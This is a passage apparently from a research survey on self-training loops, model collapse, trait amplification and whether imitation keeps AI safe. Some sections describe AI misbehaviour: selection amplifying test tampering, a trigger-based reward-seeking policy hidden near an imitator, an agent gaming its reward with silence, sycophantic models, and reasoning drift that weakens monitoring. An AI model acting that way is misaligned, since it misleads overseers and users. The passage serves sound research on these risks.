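By round 100, human data make up only 1% of the accumulated data, but the error stays bounded because the synthetic batches from early rounds are close to the human data. Accumulation preserves variety for a similar reason. In the earlier example of two equally common methods and ten samples per round, the average chance that two outputs use different methods fell to 17% in ten rounds. If the loop started with ten human examples, split evenly between the methods, and never discarded anything, that chance would level off at about 47%.

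Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on short children's stories. Test loss rose over the rounds when synthetic stories replaced the originals, but stayed level or fell when synthetic stories were added to them. Under replacement, larger synthetic data sets slowed this rise but didn't stop it, so the benefit of accumulation did not come only from having more data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the original data even when no human wrote them.

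The results for images were less reassuring. When a model of human faces trained on accumulating data, its error still rose, though much more slowly than when new data replaced the old, and it seemed to stop generating details such as glasses. The theorem also assumes conditions that real training may not meet: a linear model with more data points than features, the same inputs and noise level in every round, batches of equal size, and original data that are never removed.

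Bounded error can still be far higher than the error from the same amount of human data, as the last row of the table shows. Compared with one batch of human data, a hundred would cut the error about a hundredfold, whereas adding 99 synthetic batches to the one human batch raises it by 63%. Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition, and *Position* (Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) identifies eight in use. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count only error that grows without limit. Others use the term when more synthetic data stops bringing the gains that human data would, and Dohmatob and colleagues (2025) reported a "strong" form of collapse even when the synthetic share was small.

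### How much human data is enough

When data accumulates over the rounds, the human share shrinks towards zero. Other loops keep that share constant by mixing the original human data with output from only the latest model in each round. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* that, for a simple statistical language model, collapse is unavoidable with synthetic data alone. They also estimate how much synthetic data a mix can contain while still avoiding collapse.

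Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, give a condition that covers many kinds of model. Let λ be the number of synthetic examples per human example. A model that starts close enough to the best one of its type will return to it over repeated rounds if

λ · (1 + Lε/α) < 1/2

Here ε is the distance between the best available model and the human data, α measures how strongly training on human data pulls a model back towards the best one, and L measures how much this pull can vary with the data. If the model can match the data perfectly, ε is zero and the condition holds only if human data makes up more than two-thirds of the mix. If Lε/α is 1, the share must be more than 80%.

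This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose a model only has to estimate an average, and sampling noise is negligible. If 10% of the data are human, each round removes 10% of the model's error, so even a small share eventually brings the model back to the human average. Bertrand and colleagues found that an image model trained on half real and half synthetic faces produced images about as good as one trained only on real faces. Their theorem assumes unlimited samples, but they also prove that with finite samples the model is likely to stay near the best model. Human data act somewhat like a fixed anchor because they pull the model towards the same distribution in every round.

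### What selection changes

With a filter, a model trained on its own outputs moves in a particular direction instead of drifting aimlessly. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024), Ferbach and colleagues studied loops in which people choose among a model's outputs and the model is trained on their choices. Without human data in the mix, the model moves towards the outputs those people prefer most.

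For example, suppose that 10% of a model's answers are in a style that users like, and that each training example is the user's choice between two answers. When only one of the two is in that style, users pick it 73% of the time, as the usual mathematical model of preferences predicts for a reward difference of 1. If the model fits the chosen answers exactly, the style's share rises to 14% after one round, 47% after five and 92% after ten. If half of each round's data instead came from people who used the style 10% of the time, its share would level off at about 16%, so the human data that protect a model from collapse also limit what curation can achieve.

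Mixing in real data gives limited protection when the curation is malicious. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) tested such attacks on a model that generates small images. Adding real images brought the outputs closer to the real distribution, but a limited amount was not enough to defend against the attack.

Feng and colleagues argue in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) that a filter doesn't need to be perfect to prevent collapse. A simple example shows why there may be a threshold for the share of wrong answers it can pass. Suppose each round of training turns one correct answer in twenty into a wrong one. Without a filter, accuracy would eventually fall to zero. With a filter that passes every correct answer and half of the wrong ones, accuracy would settle at 90%. If the filter passed 90% of wrong answers, accuracy would settle at 50%, and if it passed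 95% or more, accuracy would fall to zero.

The effects of curation are harder to predict when models train on each other's outputs. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, analysed two models, each with its own users. One might write captions for images, for example, and the other draw images from captions. Each trains on real data, outputs that people have selected, and synthetic data, some of which comes from the other model. If both use enough real data, the system converges to a stable point.

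More curation always brings a single isolated model's stable point closer to what users want, but it can do the opposite when two models train on each other's outputs. Curating the caption model's outputs changes the data that the image model learns from, and the image model's outputs return to the caption model's training data. If this indirect effect opposes the direct effect of curation and is larger, the caption model serves its own users less well. The theorems assume training objectives with a single minimum, which neural networks generally lack, but Zhang and colleagues also found in experiments that more curation did not always help.

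### Tests on larger models

Studies reporting collapse have mostly used small models and unfiltered text, while those reporting improvement have mostly used capable models and carefully designed loops. To separate these factors, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, ran an unfiltered loop with OLMo-2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, the latest model generated a billion tokens of text and was then trained on them. It generated each text either with no prompt or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a passage in its original training data.

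Average scores on six benchmarks fell in every version, from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0 for the 7B model and from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6 for the 13B model. The paper calls this collapse, although the losses are small. They show that training a capable model on whatever it writes is not enough to improve it. Training on a billion tokens of real text raised the 7B model's average. It did not raise the 13B model's, but it avoided most or all of the loss from synthetic text.

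Nakamura and colleagues found no consistent link between the scores and the variety of the synthetic text, and they blame the text's quality instead. When GPT-4o compared synthetic passages with original ones for the 7B model without prompts, it chose the originals 86% of the time in the first round and 98% in the third. Filtering by perplexity did not raise the average score above the base model's. That filter uses only the model's own probabilities, so it adds no outside information about whether a text is true or useful.

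They conclude that successful self-training probably depends on human-designed pipelines that bring in "external intelligence". Their results fit this view, but they did not test an answer key, a program checker or an independent judge.

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested a judge, drawing on a theory about how languages change as each generation learns from the last. In that theory, a language drifts towards whatever is easiest to learn when learners only imitate, but keeps a systematic relation between form and meaning when they must also use it to communicate.

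Guo and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B for ten rounds. Each round restarted from the original model and used 50,000 passages written by the latest model. They compared keeping every passage, keeping a random 70%, and keeping the 70% that a larger LLaMA model rated highest for answering questions, consistency and ease of summarising. The table shows how closely differences in sentence structure tracked differences in meaning, with higher scores indicating closer tracking.

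| Round | No filter | Random 70% | Best 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.47 | – | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.44 | – | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |

Discarding 30% of passages at random made no significant difference, so the benefit came from how the judge chose passages. A judge from a different model family gave similar results, as did a second base model, Mistral-7B. Because of the early rise without a filter, the start of a decline could have looked like improvement in a test of only three rounds.

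The starting text had little lasting influence on the unfiltered loop. When Guo and colleagues started with artificially regular text, the score fell from 0.52 to 0.33 by the tenth round, close to the 0.31 reached when they started with natural text. The seeds lost their influence similarly in some cases of semantic drift. With the quality filter, the final score was 0.48, above the average of 0.43 for human-written text, so the filter prevented the decline but did not keep the model at the human level.

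## Changes in style, language and character over rounds

An answer key checks only the final answer, so a solution's tone, language and clarity can change without affecting whether it passes. A trait that correlates with correctness will still spread, even though the filter doesn't check for it. Suppose a model writes 20% of its solutions in a terse style, and 60% of the terse solutions pass the filter but only 40% of the others do. If the model fits the kept solutions exactly, its terse share rises to 27% after one round. If each later round brings new problems on which terseness has the same advantage, the share reaches 36% and then 46%.

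### Planting a trait and training on the outputs

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to a trait without a filter for correctness. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing.) They fine-tuned models to show one of seven traits, then trained successive models on their predecessors' outputs. The traits were mystical bliss, superstitious faith in luck, sycophancy, hopelessness, misanthropy, pessimism about shares in the chipmaker NVIDIA, and misalignment, which they instilled using examples of risky financial advice.

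For each trait, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rated answers to 12 questions, giving each answer one score from 1 to 100 for the strength of the trait and another for coherence. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points higher than in the model where they had first introduced it.

Two of the three training methods used plain imitation, in which models learned either from their predecessors' answers to users' questions or from documents their predecessors had written. Each round normally restarted from the initial model. With both methods, the trait mostly stayed level or faded. Of 270 document-training runs, 12 amplified the trait: bliss in five, pessimism about NVIDIA in five and misalignment in two.

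Small changes in the amount of data could reverse the result. The belief in luck grew over the rounds when it was planted with 24 examples, but with 26 it had almost vanished by the sixth round. With larger data sets, traits mostly stayed steady, in one experiment for 20 rounds.

Amplification usually made the outputs less coherent. The luckiest model ended up writing little except strings of lucky emojis, and a hopeless one kept repeating "I'm sorry". Sycophancy is a worrying exception, because some of the sycophantic models stayed fluent on the surface while praising users for plans such as stopping their medication.

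Roe and colleagues also repeated the question-answering runs that had amplified a trait. When they started from the same model, with the trait already planted, and used new random seeds from there, 43 of 170 repeats amplified the trait again. When they also planted the trait afresh, only one of 170 did. The second figure probably exaggerates how fragile amplification is, because many of the retrained models hardly had the trait to begin with. The researchers had chosen a number of planting examples near a threshold, and for hopelessness, going from 14 examples to 16 raised the initial score from about 5 to 40.

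### Why preference training amplified traits

The third method was preference training, with preferred answers from the latest model and rejected ones from the initial model, to imitate users who consistently prefer newer outputs. When each round continued from the latest model, belief in luck and bliss grew strongly, misanthropy grew moderately and misalignment barely changed. Coherence scores mostly stayed high, although sentences became much shorter in some runs.

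Continuing from the latest weights was not enough by itself to cause this. Roe and colleagues found no significant amplification when they trained a model continuously on its own documents. A model that imitates its predecessor exactly does not amplify its traits, whereas this form of preference training rewards whatever distinguishes the latest model from the initial one.

The loss has the same form as the one in SPIN, so the same derivation gives its exact solution:

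πₜ₊₁(y|x) ∝ anchor(y|x) · [πₜ(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]^(1/β)

Here π₀ is the initial model, and the anchor is whichever model the round starts from. In SPIN, the difference the model learns from shrinks over the rounds, but here the difference from π₀ grows as the trait does. If training continues from πₜ, an exact update multiplies the log-ratio between the latest model and π₀ by 1 + 1/β (11 when β = 0.1), apart from a normalising constant.

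Restarting from π₀ in every round mostly removed the amplification. According to the formula, an exact update after a restart would still multiply the log-ratio by 1/β, or 10, so this protection probably depends on training only a little in each round. In the main runs, each round made a single pass through 40 to 160 pairs of answers, which was presumably too little to rebuild the trait from nothing and then strengthen it. With a constant learning rate and a larger data set, the trait grew somewhat despite the restarts but stopped growing after the second round.

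Roe and colleagues recommend limiting how many rounds of preference training build on one another. This seems sensible for developers who repeatedly update a model on user feedback, particularly if users reward flattery. But the experiments used small data sets and single-turn questions, and the simulated users' preference for the trait never weakened.

### Biases that did grow

In an earlier experiment, plain imitation seemed to amplify political bias. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 American news articles, divided equally between left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then wrote continuations of passages from those articles, the next model was trained on these continuations, and so on for ten rounds. A classifier labelled 46.8% of GPT-2's articles as right-leaning before fine-tuning, 53.7% after fine-tuning on the balanced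 human articles, and 67.6% after six rounds on synthetic ones.

GPT-2's habit of always choosing the most likely next token, an extreme form of sharpening, could explain much of this. If a phrase with a rightward slant was even slightly more likely than the alternative, the model wrote it every time. Roe and colleagues drew random samples, which preserve a model's proportions much better.

The classifier's labels for later rounds are also hard to interpret because the text was becoming incoherent. For example, the classifier gave a 58% probability of being right-leaning to a tenth-round article that mostly repeated the words "the president".

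Even so, Wang and colleagues argue that growing bias and declining quality are separate processes. Of GPT-2's 9,216 output neurons, 3,243 had weight changes that correlated with changes in bias, and 1,033 had weight changes that correlated with changes in quality. The two groups shared 389 neurons, close to the roughly 364 expected by chance. This fits their view, although such correlations cannot show which neurons caused either change.

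Keeping a random 10% of the human articles in each round brought the right-leaning share down to 41.9% by the tenth round. When the same was done in a second experiment that began with only centrist articles, the centrist share still rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. In both experiments, the human articles pulled the model towards their own mix, which was balanced in the first and entirely centrist in the second. Wang and colleagues nevertheless interpret the second result as a failure to prevent bias amplification.

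*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) trained a small Qwen model on 27,752 human biographies from 28 occupations, then for five rounds on biographies the model had written itself. The model either completed the opening of a human biography or wrote a new one after seeing three human examples. The table gives a score for how unequally the model recognised men's and women's occupations, with higher numbers meaning a larger gap.

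| Biographies and training | After human data | Round 1 | Highest | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed, continuing from latest model | 13.2 | 15.8 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| New, continuing from latest model | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| Completed, restarting each round | 13.2 | 17.5 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| New, restarting each round | 13.2 | 16.4 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

The gap grew in most cases, but much of the increase came in the first round, so the results are only weak evidence that it compounds steadily. The score could also move by four points between neighbouring rounds. In the second row, the gap narrowed again as the model deteriorated. The model's score on MMLU, where each question has four options, fell from 42.1% to 24.6%, which is no better than guessing. A model that guessed everyone's occupation at random would have no gender gap, so the final gap of 13.5 is not evidence of fairness.

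Restarting did not prevent the bias here, although it mostly prevented the traits in preference training. This is probably because the untrained Qwen model already associated occupations with gender and GPT-2 already leaned to the right, so each restart returned the model to weights that favoured the bias. Roe and colleagues mostly planted traits that the initial model lacked or showed only weakly, so each restart worked against those traits.

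This fits a theory of repeated learning in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024). As Roe and colleagues summarise it, the paper treats models as Bayesian learners and proves that repeated training strengthens biases in their prior, meaning the tendencies they have before seeing the data. On this account, a trait should grow stronger if the new model already leans towards it, while a habit foreign to the model may well fade.

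### Traits hidden in the data

Developers could add a filter that removes visibly biased or sycophantic outputs. But Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a trait can pass through data in which it never appears, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment and investigate when it works:

1. A teacher model receives an instruction to love cats, then continues sequences of three-digit numbers.
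2. A filter discards anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. A student model trains on the remaining sequences without seeing the instruction.
4. Asked for its favourite animal, the student says "cat" more often than before.

The instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. Nief and colleagues cite work by Schrodi and colleagues, who traced the effect to tokens that the teacher and student would predict differently. Leaving those tokens out of training eliminated the effect. One explanation is that preferences for cats and for certain digits are entangled inside the model, so learning to prefer the digits also teaches it to prefer cats. A student with the same base weights as its teacher would share these entanglements, while a different model might have no link between those digits and cats.

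The effect was quite fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones. A setting called the rank determines how many are added. For Qwen2.5-7B, the preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect weakened at much higher or lower ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

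How often the trait appeared also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. Without this training, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers about its favourite animal. After training at rank 32 on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when the system prompt was the same as in training, but in only 12.9% when the prompt was empty. An evaluation with a different prompt could therefore miss a trait that the model would show in use.

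Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in several of OpenAI's models, using the company's fine-tuning service. OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models, so these results cannot test the claim that the effect depends on LoRA.

In a self-training loop, the teacher is the previous round's model, so the student almost always shares its base model. If training continues from the latest weights, the student already has the teacher's trait. Subliminal learning matters more when each round restarts from the base model, because the student can pick up the trait again from data that looks clean. Filtering for correct answers wouldn't prevent this, and neither would searching the data for explicit mentions of the trait.

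Even so, a hidden trait would not necessarily grow. Traits plainly visible in the data mostly stayed level or faded over Roe and colleagues' imitation rounds, and a faint trace in the choice of digits seems likely to fade faster. Nief and colleagues' results are reassuring about this particular route for a loop that trains all of a model's weights.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero's mixed languages

The language a model reasons in can also drift. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with rewards for correct answers and for marking where its reasoning began and ended, but placed no other conditions on the reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single solution. The base model had learned from text in several languages, mainly those two, and a correct answer earned the same reward whatever language the reasoning was in.

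The training penalized moving away from an anchor model, but very weakly. The penalty's coefficient was 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the anchor with the latest model every 400 steps of a 10,400-step run. Even with a fixed anchor and a maximum reward of 1, the earlier formula r_max/β would give a limit of 1,000 nats.

For R1, the main remedy was the extra reward for staying in one language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

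The language reward made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance. The drop suggests that switching languages helped the model a little, or at least that holding it to one language interfered with other improvements. The reward is a narrow remedy because a solution written entirely in English earns it in full, even if its words have taken on meanings that readers don't share or its sentences make no sense. Mixing languages is also not necessarily inhuman, since bilingual people do it all the time, and someone who knew both languages might follow R1-Zero better than an English speaker could.

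### Drift when only the answer counts

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, give a more general account of why such changes occur. They define language drift as the average over prompts x of

KL(human(·|x) ‖ π(·|x))

where each output consists of written reasoning and an answer. The human distribution comes first, so drift becomes large when a model almost never writes something that people commonly write. Sullivan and Koller prove three theorems about this quantity:

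- **Reinforcement learning that rewards only the answer permits unlimited drift.** A model could move towards writing the least human reasoning available, followed by the right answer, without its expected reward ever falling.
- **Supervised fine-tuning towards a fixed distribution has a finite limit on drift.** The fit to the target never gets worse in their definition of a training run, and the target is a fixed distance from human language.
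- **Any limit on drift also limits reward.** For every limit, there is a looser one that permits a higher expected reward.

The first theorem shows that extreme drift is possible, but not that it is likely. It also assumes that nothing penalises distance from the base model. The second theorem protects self-training less than it might seem to, because the target changes whenever a new model generates the data. Each round has its own limit, and these limits could rise from round to round.

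The third theorem does not prove that capable models must become unreadable, because drift can grow through higher accuracy alone. Suppose people solve a problem 60% of the time and a model solves it 99% of the time, but the model writes correct solutions exactly as people write correct ones, and wrong solutions exactly as people write wrong ones. Its drift is 0.6·ln(0.6/0.99) + 0.4·ln(0.4/0.01), or about 1.2 nats. At 99.9% accuracy the drift is about 2.1 nats, and it goes to infinity as the error rate approaches zero, even though every solution remains readable.

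Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in this theorem can come entirely from the answers. They still count it as language drift, arguing that if a model writes human-like reasoning and then gives the right answer to a problem people usually get wrong, its words must have changed meaning. However, a model could instead write a correct argument that people rarely think of but can easily follow once they see it, as with many good proofs.

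To test readability more directly, they trained three base models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school word problems, some by imitating worked solutions and some by reinforcement learning, with five runs of each. Three small instruction-tuned models then read the beginning of each solution, without seeing the question, and guessed the answer it would reach. A negative number in the last two columns means that these readers guessed the answer less well after reinforcement learning than after imitation, comparing versions with similar accuracy.

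| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after reinforcement learning (%) | Readability to other models | Readability to separately trained copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8 | 23 | −0.28 | −0.15 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 3 | 12 | −0.18 | −0.14 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61 | 79 | 0.01 | 0.39 |

The starting accuracies include problems that the base model answered correctly before going on to write another question. Much of Qwen's gain came from learning to stop after answering, so reinforcement learning could mostly use what the model already did. Llama and Gemma had to learn much more, and their solutions became harder to read. Sullivan and Koller conclude that models drift when they discover new behaviour. Three models are too few to establish this, particularly as Qwen, the one exception, also differs from the other two in its design and earlier training.

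No people took part as readers. The measure depends on how early a reader can guess the answer, so a solution with its key step in the last line would score badly even if a person found it clear. One change in a Llama example would confuse people, however, because the model mixed up the price of a dog with the price of grooming it.

The last column bears on whether AI systems could read models' reasoning on people's behalf. Copies of Llama and Gemma that had gone through the same reinforcement learning, differing only in their random seeds, were worse at following one another's reasoning than copies trained by imitation were. The copies had apparently changed in different ways, so a model may not reliably interpret the reasoning of another copy trained on the same problems.

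Strange reasoning can also be useful to the model that writes it. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 study by Jose, which found that recent reasoning models sometimes write passages that make no sense to people, and that deleting them considerably lowers performance. A filter that deleted unreadable text might make the solutions look better while removing steps the model needs.

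## Whether a self-trained model still counts as an imitator of people

The hope that imitation will keep an AI system safe rests on an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. The system does only things that a person in its place might plausibly do.
2. People rarely do catastrophic things.
3. Therefore, the system will rarely do catastrophic things.

In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and then does it. The user can be confident that it won't plot to take over the world, unless the user would do that in its place. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, answer six arguments that an advanced imitator would be an extinction risk. They also argue that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people with such control would accept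 human extinction, so a system that did both would be a terrible imitation of anyone. Conjecture wants systems that are as safe as people for the same reasons that people are. Its proposed test is that replacing the people in any organisation with such systems should not drastically change how the organisation behaves.

The argument as stated is incomplete, because a person might do almost anything once in a million tries. The conclusion follows only if the system does dangerous things about as rarely as people do. Imitation training is meant to match how often people do things as well as what they do, but self-training is not.

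### When selection multiplies rare acts

Suppose a base model tampers with the tests in one programming attempt out of 1,000, as a few people would. It solves a certain problem honestly in one attempt out of 100, and the filter passes both kinds of attempt. If the next model fits the kept outputs exactly, it tampers 9% of the time. On a harder problem that the base model solves honestly once in 10,000 attempts, the next model tampers 91% of the time. A person might still tamper with the tests, and people rarely do, but the unstated premise that the system tampers about as rarely as people is now false.

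Cohen and Hutter would probably accept this, since they contrast imitators with reinforcement learning agents trained to be as competent as possible. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning falls somewhere between the two, because its training step is ordinary imitation but its examples are selected for success.

Self-training weakens some of Cohen and Hutter's rebuttals. One of the six arguments they address, which they attribute to David Krueger, is that "accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler description than "accomplish X as a person would", so an imitator might learn the simpler one. They reply that human data contain plenty of behaviour that is far from optimal, and that nobody could build a data set of purely optimal actions because people can't generally recognise them. But an exact verifier can recognise success, and a self-training loop keeps only successes. The kept solutions are still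 far from the optimality that worries Krueger, which involves seizing resources to guarantee a result, but they contain less evidence against the simpler description than human data do.

In another rebuttal, Cohen and Hutter argue that training would gradually remove a hidden subroutine with goals of its own, because it does nothing to improve predictions of people. But when a model trains on its own filtered outputs, such a subroutine might survive if it helped outputs pass the filter.

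### When training reaches acts that no person has shown

Some self-trained models solve problems by combining skills in ways that did not appear in their training examples, and AlphaGo Zero came to prefer a corner sequence that people had not known. In such cases, the premise that the system does only what a person might plausibly do can fail. People's good record is then no longer direct evidence about the system.

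Departing from human behaviour isn't always bad. Arbital has an example from Christiano in which a person stacks some blocks in three seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over the other 5%. A robot can knock the blocks over just as a person does, but it needs ten seconds to stack them. If it always knocks them over, its KL divergence from the person is ln 20, or 3.0 nats. If it has any chance of stacking them slowly, the divergence is infinite, because the person never does that. By this measure, the closest imitation knocks the blocks over every time, and the useful behaviour is one that no person shows. Christiano concludes that nobody has a guarantee that a copycat "won't do anything I wouldn't do", and that nobody should want one. He suggests falling back on maximising something, such as a rater's score, which reintroduces selection.

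Defenders of the argument can reply that even new acts may be those of a human-like character. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters from human text, and that later training selects and refines one of them. On this view, training on an answer makes the model more like whoever would have given it. That would explain why models trained to write insecure code sometimes also express a desire to harm people, and why this mostly stops if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code.

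If Marks and colleagues are right, a self-trained model may remain human-like for longer than its distance from π0 would suggest, though they are unsure how complete their account is. But a filter that passes tampering could select a character who cheats. The characters a model can imitate also include fictional AIs, which quite often do catastrophic things. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model said its goal was to make paperclips, a standard example from writing about AI takeover.

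Psychology experiments provide some direct evidence on whether trained models still behave like people. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how well models predict the choices of 208,021 participants in such experiments. Base models did better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The gap was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. Among instruction-tuned Qwen models, it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

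These results don't show the effect of self-training alone, because post-training also uses human-written answers and the outputs of other models. Predicting whether someone will recognise "seaplane" as a word is also very different from predicting catastrophes. Further training can also bring a model closer to people. Binz and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on human choices predicted people better on new tasks, by 0.28 standard deviations.

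### Why a limit on distance from an imitator may not be enough

Developers could try to restrain selection by limiting KL divergence from π0. Cohen and colleagues show that this can fail even if π0 is an ideal predictor of people. They consider a Bayesian imitator that entertains every computer program that might describe the person, and starts by giving a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. The proof goes roughly as follows:

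1. Take any program that predicts the person. Write a second program that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and then pursues reward as effectively as it can.
2. Both programs have made the same predictions so far, so the data can't favour either.
3. If the switch adds Δ bits to the program, the imitator must still give the second program at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first.
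4. An agent that starts pursuing reward when the event happens is therefore at most Δ·ln 2 nats from the imitator, however long it continues.

If the switch took 40 bits (about 27.7 nats), a limit of 28 nats would permit it. The event that triggers the switch can be as simple as the arrival of a particular time step, and the agent can imitate people until then without using any of that limit. More human data helps very little. As the data grows, fewer simple events remain unprecedented, but the complexity of the simplest one that remains grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

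Limiting total variation distance from the base model would be worse than limiting KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise expected reward, even if the base model imitates people perfectly. A finite KL divergence at least means that anything impossible under the base model stays impossible.

They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an openly available language model. Mixtral wrote the student's side of a conversation, and an agent built on the same model wrote the teacher's. The agent received a higher reward when a separate program judged the student's replies to be more positive. The agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral could not exceed 10 or 20 nats per conversation, a stricter control than the usual penalty.

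The teacher agent learned to stay silent, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, which made mutual silence a safe way to collect it. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent spent much of it on the first few turns, after which staying silent used almost none. It also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it went silent less consistently. GPT-3.5 preferred the original Mixtral's teaching in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat agent and 85% of those with the 10-nat agent.

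A divergence budget of 10 nats is enough to make something that happens once in 22,000 conversations happen every time. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly answer remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from people than from Mixtral. When they doubled the length of the conversation but kept the total budget the same, silence was about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, so a low average divergence per token is not reassuring.

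The theory is a limited guide to practice. Its ideal imitator is impossible to compute, and the theorem proves that a dangerous policy can lie close to the imitator, not that training would find it. Such a policy is dangerous only if pursuing maximum reward is dangerous, which Cohen and colleagues argue for separately. Their experiment used a crude reward, and they discarded one of the four 10-nat runs because the agent had not learned to earn much reward. A loop that filters single answers to mathematics problems also gives a model much less opportunity to wait for an unusual event. The experiment's simpler lesson may still apply, since a filter can favour a habit that is easy to adopt and hardly ever found in people.

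### Imitators that ask for help

Cohen and colleagues propose using a more cautious, "pessimistic" imitator as the anchor. Suppose three plausible models of a person assign probabilities of 30%, 20% and 0% to an action. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages these probabilities, weighted by each model's plausibility. The pessimistic imitator uses the lowest, 0%. Because it does this for every action, its probabilities usually add up to less than 100%, and it hands the decision to the person with the remaining probability.

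Cohen and colleagues summarise the rule of limiting KL divergence from the pessimistic imitator as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". If the plausible models include a correct model of the person, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does, so any limit on KL divergence from it is at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the person.

The imitator comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, which tested it in a simulation of a travel agent choosing restaurants for three fussy clients. Over 20 runs, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 time steps, many of which needed no decision, and no client quit. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) studies a related goal, avoiding catastrophe nearly as well as a human mentor while asking for help less and less often. In *Safe Learning Under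 Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent asks whenever its situation is too different from those it has already asked about.

Nobody knows how to build the pessimistic imitator at the scale of a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible. They also accept that it would limit how far a system could surpass people.

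The guarantee is hard to apply to self-training because the imitator updates its beliefs only on actions that the person chose. If a loop added the model's own outputs to that record, the models it considers plausible would gradually shift to describing the loop, and the guarantee would no longer be about the person.

Pessimism is easier to apply to the filter. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that an ordinary reward model gave much better results with a KL penalty than without one, while a pessimistic reward model gave better results without the penalty. Pessimism makes the filter harder to exploit, but it doesn't keep the model's behaviour humanlike.

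### Iterated amplification

Another way to go beyond what one person can do is to imitate a person who has help. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned this idea into a loop called iterated amplification:

1. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones.
2. Copies of the current model answer the easier questions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
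4. The model trains to predict that answer directly.

At first the copies are useless, so the model learns only what the person can answer alone. It can then help the person with slightly harder questions, learn from those answers, and help with harder ones still. The loop resembles expert iteration, with the person and the copies replacing the search, but it has no external score for judging answers.

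Christiano's scheme is appealing for safety because the model always imitates people working together. A commenter on *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of the scheme, calculates that if the person always has two copies of the model to help, the model after n rounds imitates a group of 2ⁿ − 1 people, or 1,023 people after ten rounds. The commenter considers this safe, but does not consider it safe to train the next model to maximise a reward supplied by the person and the copies.

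This is safe only if large groups are as reluctant as individuals to do catastrophic things, even when each member sees only a small part of the problem, and that is far from obvious. One reader objected to Conjecture's proposal on similar grounds, pointing out that people don't seem to know how to build companies or economies that behave safely.

Small failure rates also add up. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, calculates that if a model misbehaves in 1% of decisions and any failure ruins the result, a result that combines ten decisions fails 9.6% of the time. With 1,023 decisions, failure would be almost certain. Amplification therefore needs a way to make failures rarer as well as make the model more capable.

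Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the true answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to break questions up, instead of tens of millions of answers. But a hand-written program did the person's job, so the experiment doesn't show that people can break up real problems this way. Christiano and colleagues also note that the trained model may solve a task quite differently from the procedure that generated its training data. A person could therefore understand every step of the procedure and still not know how the model works.

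### Keeping some of the benefits

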